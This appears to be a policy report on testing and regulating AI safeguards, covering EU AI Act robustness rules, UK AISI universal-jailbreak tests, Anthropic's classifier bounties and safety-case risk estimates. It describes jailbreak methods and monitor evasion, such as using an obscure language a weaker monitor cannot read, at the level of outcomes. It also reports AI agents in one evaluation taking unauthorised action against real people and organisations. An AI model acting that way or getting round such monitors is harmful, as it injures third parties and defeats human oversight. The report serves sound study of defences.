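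The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, taking account of how they release it. If a decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, they must test how well the safeguard works and how an attacker might get around it. They must normally bring in independent evaluators. But the companies themselves decide what level of risk is acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues criticise both the Code and the Act for leaving robustness underspecified. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

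The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The power to fine model providers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Office will interpret "adequate".

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If the recruitment company had built its own general-purpose model, it would answer to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

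### A ban that depends on safeguards

Under one new rule, whether a company may sell a system depends on the quality of its safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

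According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The assessment must take account of foreseeable ways around them. When someone reports a new one, the provider must take reasonable corrective action.

This rule is much easier to test than Article 15. The forbidden output is specific, and "reproducible" suggests that one freak result would not count, but a jailbreak that works repeatedly could. The words "significant technical modification" probably exclude attackers who retrain a downloaded model. There is still no maximum success rate, and a successful test on images of children may produce illegal material. The recitals allow for legitimate red-teaming, but the exemption depends on national law.

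### Should the law contain a number?

The best argument for vague wording is that Article 15 has to cover thousands of different products for many years. The FIDO Alliance's limit for fake faces would not apply to a medical scanner. Numerical limits also go out of date. The Alliance sharply tightened its draft limits within about two years, and few legislatures can revise a law that quickly. Setting a fixed limit on a fixed test would also encourage companies to prepare for the test, and no company could meet a requirement for complete protection.

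Levy and Perl reply that somebody chooses an acceptable failure rate anyway. If the law and the standards don't, the company does, perhaps without writing it down. For most Annex III systems, the same company then certifies that it has met the requirement. This is unfair to people who bear the risk without a say in it, such as the honest applicant who loses a place on the shortlist. It also hurts careful companies, which can't tell whether they have done enough and may lose sales to rivals that do less.

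The reasons for keeping the Act's robustness requirement vague apply less well to an individual product. By the time a company tests its recruitment software, it knows what the software does, who might attack it and what harm a successful attack could do. Before the test, it could state the attacker's assumed skill and budget and the highest acceptable rates of successful attacks and false positives. The Commission's guidelines or prEN 18282 could require this without setting the same limits for every company. Some companies would choose lenient limits, but an authority could compare them with those of similar products, and it could order the withdrawal of a system that failed to meet its provider's own limits.

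## Safeguard tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models with the developers' permission, unlike the EU's AI Office, which can test some of the same companies' general-purpose models without it. The British government set up AISI in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Much of its work measures capability, such as whether a model can plan a laboratory experiment or hack into a network, but it also has a red team that attacks safeguards.

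AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In December 2025 it announced a wider research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

### How a test runs

A test needs an agreed threat model. AISI usually plays a customer who wants help that the company's policy forbids, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The company explains its policy in detail and may also supply the forbidden requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. Testing against the policy is reasonable because it defines what the safeguards are meant to stop, but the test may miss harms that the policy overlooks.

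The testers are experts, and they get far more help than a real customer would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), prototypes of safeguards before launch, internal documents on known weaknesses, and live scores from the safety classifiers. With the scores, testers could see how close a failed request came to succeeding, while an ordinary attacker sees only that it failed. They also had several versions of the model, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones.

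AISI looks for a universal jailbreak in these tests. It grades the accuracy of the model's answers as well as how often the model complies, because a jailbreak can make the answers worse. To judge accuracy, AISI compares the answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards. A strong jailbreak comes close to the same accuracy. Even if the model complies often and answers accurately, the risk may not be high, since a novice might be unable to use the answers.

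AISI reports what it finds, the company repairs the safeguards, and AISI attacks again. Some repairs block only the reported attack, but Anthropic says that one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its first public analysis of two years of testing, appeared in December 2025. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but some had taken much longer to break than others:

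| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | Earlier model: 10 minutes | Later model: more than 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least 10 times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | Non-biological: 10 minutes | Biological: 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | Open: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours |

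The times measure expert work. The first row's difference between ten minutes and seven hours is a factor of 42, which AISI describes as about 40. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations".

The figure compares one test of one model with one test of another, although the wording suggests a trend. AISI names neither model and does not say whether the same company made both. The tests also involved different kinds of work. For the earlier model, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For the later model, the expert had to invent a new, complex attack. If that attack had already been online, the second test might also have taken minutes.

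Luck matters as well. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching, and that two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is then

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

For $r=42$ this is about 2.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the pair of models was chosen in advance. But ten equally hard systems would make 45 pairs, and on average about two of them would differ by a factor of 42 or more in either direction. AISI presents its pair as an example of progress, not as a random sample.

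The improvement is probably real. Breaking the later model required a new attack, which suggests that the published ones no longer worked, and several companies had added layers of safeguards in the meantime. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Replacing the later model with the weaker of the two recent models in the second row would cut the gain from 40-fold to threefold. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured.

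### Why biology is better defended

Companies choose which kinds of misuse to defend against, and some monitoring systems cover only one. Biological weapons have been a priority. Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against, because a safeguard can block the most dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. In computer security, by contrast, the same request may come from a criminal or from an employee checking their employer's network.

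OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its July 2026 models, gives results for its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, so its miss rate was almost four times as high in cybersecurity.

Coverage is uneven even within a category. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, with no jailbreak at all.

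### Smarter models are not necessarily safer

AISI found that models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness to attack. It measured robustness using attacks from a public competition on AI agents, and capability using scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$).

A model's capability can even help an attacker. If the model understands an obscure language or code that the smaller AI system monitoring it does not, the attacker and the model can converse without the monitor understanding them. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues relies on the same mismatch between a strong model and a weak filter. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing its defences.

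Later results from OpenAI are weak evidence for this explanation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, refused 73.8% of a set of high-risk biology attacks, while the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement in the family's top model, GPT-6 Astra. But the attacks were written to beat the earlier models, which exaggerates the gap, and some of Luna's high scores may come from refusing too much.

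### The 2026 results

In April 2026 OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

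OpenAI did have other evidence that its repairs worked, since the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that separate teams of outside testers had found. This evidence doesn't show that the repairs would work against new attacks.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for the family's top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, and its fixes cut the success rate of the most effective one from 10% to zero. Four private firms tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch.

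AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The zero in OpenAI's automated test therefore applied to only one attack.

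*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (June 2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reported a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which AISI had jailbroken within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks. In February, AISI had announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that experts will need less time to break a given safeguard.

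Less public evidence is available for the models released that autumn. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The jailbreak section of its system card covers OpenAI's own tests, one by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others by four private firms, but none by AISI. The private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included that the jailbreak preserve the model's ability to do the task. The safeguards may have improved a great deal, but this result is hard to compare with AISI's earlier ones because the testers, and possibly the criteria, were different.

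Anthropic did not give AISI its newest model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That model underlies both Claude Fable 5.1 and the more restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but AISI could not check this before launch.

### What hours of effort measure

AISI's first pair of models shows why an attack success rate is not enough to judge a model's safeguards. The two models differed in how much work the expert had to do to find a jailbreak. Once the expert had found one, it worked 98% of the time on the earlier model and 89% of the time on the later one, so the models were almost equally weak by that measure.

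A measure based on one expert's time is imprecise. If the chance of success is the same in every minute and a single search succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. Timing several experts who work separately and do not share ideas would give a much better estimate.

The result also depends on the attackers' skill. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the experts' seven hours to develop a similar attack on the later model. A regulator can therefore assume that amateurs would need more time, but should not assume the same of a hostile state, which could employ equally skilled people and have them work in parallel.

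Prior knowledge can shorten a test even when the safeguards have not become weaker. A team that has already attacked three versions of a system knows where to look in the fourth. OpenAI values this experience in the private firms it uses. Because testers gain experience, going from six hours on one model to "within hours" on the next does not show whether the safeguards got better or worse.

AISI also had access that customers lack. For GPT-5.6, it could read the exact wording of the policy and the written reasoning of the AI system that judged whether to block an answer, and it got immediate feedback on the classifiers' decisions. Without this access, and at risk of losing their account after repeated attempts, an outsider might need days to match what AISI did in hours, although no published test has measured the difference. Testing with extra access is still worthwhile because some attackers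 keep trying for longer than any test lasts, and internal details can leak.

The reported time to find a jailbreak depends on when the tester stops. A tester who stops at the first forbidden answer will report a much shorter time than one who needs an attack that works on nearly every request, and making the attack work over a long agent task can take longer still. If the tester gives up, the hours spent are only a lower limit on the time needed. Again assuming a constant chance of success, forty hours without a jailbreak would put the average search time above about 13 hours with 95% confidence. Reporting only that the safeguard was "unbroken" would leave out how long the tester tried.

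Even a precise figure measures only the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which many people can then use. If someone spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, that works out to about 25 seconds of effort per person. But if the company finds and blocks every new jailbreak within two days, attackers have to repeat the work every two days to keep their access. A regulator therefore needs to know how quickly the company blocks jailbreaks as well as how much effort it takes to find them.

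### What the results have changed

The tests have been most clearly useful for helping developers fix their safeguards. Anthropic says AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after release, and helped it identify which of its assumptions about attackers needed more evidence. OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in response to AISI's findings. These fixes made particular attacks harder but did not make the models secure.

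The results can also reach ministers directly, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The public gets a less detailed account in the Trends Report. The report gives no policy recommendations, and the UK government says it is not an assessment of real-world risk.

The tests can also help a government estimate how long strong safeguards on closed models will limit access to dangerous capabilities before open-weight models catch up. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A universal jailbreak found in hours could eliminate much of even this shorter delay.

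AISI cannot block a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without AISI having verified the final safeguards, and launched GPT-5.6 although AISI expected more jailbreaks to be found. A serious argument for launching GPT-5.6 was that defenders stood to gain from broad access, because OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. An attacker would also have to get past other safeguards, including account bans. But OpenAI, which stood to profit from the launch, made the final judgement about whether the benefits outweighed the risk.

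### Should testing stay voluntary and confidential?

The best argument for the voluntary system is the quality of access it gives testers. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected models, lists of known weaknesses and, at critical times, daily contact with its staff. A law could require a company to hand over a model and some documents, but it would be harder to require engineers to say where they think their system is weak. If a bad result could block a launch, the company's lawyers might advise the engineers to say as little as possible.

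Confidentiality also protects users while repairs are under way. Publishing a working jailbreak would cut the time others need to break the safeguards from hours to minutes, so AISI withholds details of its most dangerous tests.

Compulsory access would create security risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it described changes to make its testing more secure. The evaluation tested capabilities rather than safeguards, but the incident shows that a government body can also lose control of what it is testing. A law requiring companies to hand over unprotected models would need to set security requirements for the testers.

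The main weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can withhold a model when outside testing matters most. Anthropic, for example, released its model without this testing, whatever its reasons. The system also depends on foreign companies. According to eWeek, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a British institute could lack access to the most sensitive models.

AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 appear in short passages of OpenAI's reports. The Trends Report does not name the models it compares, so a hospital or bank choosing a chatbot cannot tell which one an expert broke in 30 minutes and which took hours. The company with the weaker safeguards therefore loses no customers over the result and has less reason to improve.

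The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps companies repair the safeguards it later tests and needs their goodwill to be invited back, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It has still reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but outsiders cannot check what it chose not to publish.

A government could deal with many of these problems without giving AISI a veto. It could require developers of the most capable models to allow a safeguard test before release, and publish the result after a fixed period for repairs. The result would name the model and state the type of misuse, the hours spent, the testers' access and whether the repairs had passed a retest, but would leave out the attack itself. CNAS proposes a related permanent process for the United States, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and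 assess how serious they are. Companies might share less with testers under a compulsory system, so a law would work best if it set a minimum and left deeper cooperation voluntary.

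## From test results to a release decision: Anthropic's safety classifiers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after judging for itself that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Anthropic has published much of its reasoning for a similar decision, to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That decision relied on the company's own safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers.

### Written rules and two filters

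*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its safety classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and allow. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate and reword the examples, rewrite some in the form of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. The team trains two classifiers on the resulting data, plus some ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives.

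The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every word or part of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops. Staff can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

### A bounty, an automated test and a public challenge

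Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

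None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions, but nine showed answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak for some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step. An attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the steps are unlikely to be equally hard (the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four), and an attacker may find the missing answers elsewhere.

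The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports an automated test of this version with 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. With refusal training alone, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

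Human attackers therefore spent thousands of hours on one system, while the low false positive rate was measured on another. The automated test can't fully make up for this, because its prompts did not adapt to the classifiers' responses as a human attacker would.

A public challenge in February 2025 was more informative. Anyone could try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

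Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that these four each spent at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. The mean excludes everyone who failed, including anyone who would have succeeded with more than a week. Dividing all 3,700 hours by the four successes gives 925 hours per success, which is a better guide to the effort a crowd needs, while the 50-hour mean is a better guide to what a talented attacker needs. Participants also had instant grading, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

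### What "no universal jailbreak" covered

One weakness of the output classifier was that it evaluated answers without the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that evaluates both together. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, which checks all traffic with almost no extra computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more computing. The extra computing needed for the whole system is 3.5% of what the previous generation needed. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

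Anthropic ran bounties on this system and three earlier designs, again with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of the questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
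| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last row represents about 1,736 hours of work. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes the result as "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Here that means no participant found a single method that got Claude Sonnet 4.5, while guarded by the system, to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. One participant found a high-risk attack after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, a definition this attack would probably meet.

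The third row is a reason for caution. No attack in the bounty got the system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The comparison also rests on very few high-risk attacks. If the newest system were no more robust than the previous generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing at most one such attack in 198,000 attempts. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, 1,736 hours without a complete break would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 580 hours on average. That is a good result against these participants, but the evidence that the successor is harder to break is much weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run and refuses less.

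### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards had to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" that capability.

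According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

To justify the release, Anthropic had to decide what "robust" meant. It declined to set a number, because it had no solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons from which to calculate a risk. It required itself instead to identify the likeliest routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. The argument in Anthropic's safeguards report then runs roughly as follows:

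1. A novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate.
2. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, as the bounty and the public challenge showed.
3. Anthropic would probably learn of a new one through its monitoring, its bounty (which paid up to $26,000) or the firms it hires to watch black markets.
4. It could often repair the classifiers within one to ten days.
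5. Highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would therefore be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

The evidence for the second step came from earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse less. Anthropic compared the two systems on successful attacks saved from the bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, and the old one blocked 93.1%. This is encouraging, but the attacks targeted the old system.

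For the fourth step, Anthropic trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half of its bounty attacks. This reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the classifier took less than an hour, though deploying one could take days.

Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help novices by asking 24 of them to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. With only eight people per group, a moderate benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less than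 this one did.

### The same argument with numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, set one out for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer uses red-team results to estimate harm, then compares the estimate with a limit chosen beforehand.

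The red team tries to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each team member takes. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer leaves accounts open and adds the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts.

The next step is to estimate what the delay does to real attackers. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(w)$ be the chance that an attacker succeeds after $w$ weeks of work with an unguarded assistant, and let $E(w)$ be the extra time needed to get the same help past the safeguards. Then

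$$p_{\text{post}}\big(w+E(w)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(w)$$

So the safeguards don't make success impossible. They make each level of success take longer, and some attackers give up first. The expected harm per year is

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

- $a$ is the number of attempts per year.
- $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt.
- $p(t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ weeks in total.
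- $f_T(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend.

The assistant's contribution to the harm is $R$ with the guarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second quantity uses the curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people attempt an attack, each gives up after 20 weeks, and a success does $10 million of damage. With an unguarded assistant, 20 weeks of work give an attacker a 4% chance of success, and halving the working time cuts the chance to a quarter of that. An attacker needs five answers for each 40-hour week of work, and the red team takes eight hours to extract each answer from the guarded assistant. Each week of work therefore requires another week of jailbreaking, which leaves ten useful weeks and a 1% chance of success.

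| | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year | Harm added by the assistant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.2 | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 4% | 4 | $38 million |
| Guarded assistant | 1% | 1 | $8 million |

If the developer's limit is $10 million a year, it may release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one.

The red team keeps working after release. If it learns to extract an answer in about 6.6 hours instead of eight, the estimated risk reaches the limit. The developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access before that happens, and Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this. In their simulation, which also uses illustrative numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attacks take time to prepare.

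### Do hired attackers resemble real ones?

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the average novice, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for success. That should make the estimate cautious. But a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert found, so the skill of the best attacker anywhere may matter more than the average attacker's.

Bounties also miss people who can sell a jailbreak for more than the reward. Anthropic calculates that $26,000 for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour, which is generous. The company said it would look for signs that people were withholding jailbreaks, and it later raised the top reward to $35,000. In the first bounty, participants could also stop once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so their results don't show how much more they could have obtained.

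Such an error could double the harm estimate in the invented example. If real attackers needed four hours per answer instead of eight, the added harm would be about $16 million.

Records of real misuse could help check the assumption. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted over about eight months. Such records cover only the attackers the company caught, who may be less careful than those it missed.

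### Are the harm estimates usable?

The red team can measure hours, but experts have to guess the number of attackers, their patience and the damage. Safeguard tests can't show whether the damage estimate is right. If one success in a thousand in the example caused a $100 billion disaster, the average damage per success would rise from $10 million to about $110 million, and the guarded assistant's contribution would rise from $8 million to $88 million.

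Clymer and colleagues admit that the parameters are highly uncertain, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Their argument is reasonable when the model is used to find out which assumptions matter, but approving a release because an estimate came out slightly below the limit would be risky.

Anthropic's qualitative standard avoids false precision but is hard to fail, because almost any working classifier is an obstacle and the company decides whether that obstacle is "significant". Its forecast of one day in every five to ten is more useful because it can turn out wrong. If Anthropic regularly published the share of days on which it knew of a working public jailbreak, outsiders could check the forecast.

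### What if someone shares a jailbreak?

In the example, a public universal jailbreak would cut the time needed per answer from eight hours to almost nothing. While it worked, harm would accumulate at up to $38 million a year. If such a jailbreak were available on 10% of days, the yearly total would be about $11 million, and at 20% it would be $14 million. Both totals exceed the limit, even though the safeguards passed before release.

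This calculation treats every day of access as equally useful. An attacker who needs new advice after each failed experiment gets less from an occasional day of access. But one who can ask everything in an afternoon only has to wait for a day with access, so having access one day in ten is nearly as useful as having it permanently. Anthropic considers the first kind of attacker far more likely but says it is not confident. Clymer and colleagues likewise say their approach suits attacks that take weeks, and they leave faster attacks as an open problem.

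A private jailbreak is harder to deal with because nothing prompts the developer to respond. Anthropic thinks a black-market sale is unlikely because the seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report the jailbreak for the bounty. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks itself when a novice could afford them.

### When the classifiers were off

The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting disabled the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logging of flagged messages, so the monitoring could not reveal the problem. The lapse lasted eleven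 months, while the imaginary developer's plan allows one month to respond.

Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks similar unknown problems are more likely.

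Bounties on the classifiers could not have found this fault, although the first bounty exposed a smaller fault of the same kind, a software error that let answers continue briefly after the output classifier had flagged them. A safety case therefore needs evidence both that the classifiers are running on every route to the model and that they are hard to beat.

### Who checks the company?

Anthropic writes the policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. Government testers cannot stop a release.

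The policy has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in early versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force, but the change means that a failed safeguard test has less serious consequences for Anthropic.

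In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This plan sets a minimum for the safeguards but no limit on the risk. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is based on the attacks of 2025 or current ones. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic went further and accepted more false positives, sending flagged biology requests to a less capable model.

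Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess its models and safeguards together, including evidence on the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low" while the contractor gap was still open. It raised the rating to "low" in August.

Anthropic can also redefine the capability that triggers stronger protections. The Next Web reports that the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such attackers significant help, but judges that they do not meet the new definition. It says the change better tracks the threat, which may be true, but it sells the models and so has an obvious interest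 in where the threshold is set.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of Risk Reports. It had not done so by mid-August.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also adds safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and tests them before release. Its biology filter has two stages, like Anthropic's newer one, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the first stage looks for the topic of biology rather than signs of a jailbreak. The launch of GPT-5.6 showed that finding a universal jailbreak does not automatically stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

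Google DeepMind's stated approach is closer in form to that of Clymer and colleagues. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company says it aims to justify deployments with safety cases. Such a case has to show either that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm or that safeguards keep the risk from that capability tolerably low. The paper describes what a safety case should contain, but does not show how the company used a safeguard test to decide whether to release a particular Gemini model.

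## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough to release a model. In June 2026, the US government overrode one of those decisions. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in response to a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for almost three weeks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) note in *The week that changed AI* that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

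### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave a small group of companies a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before criminals found them. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

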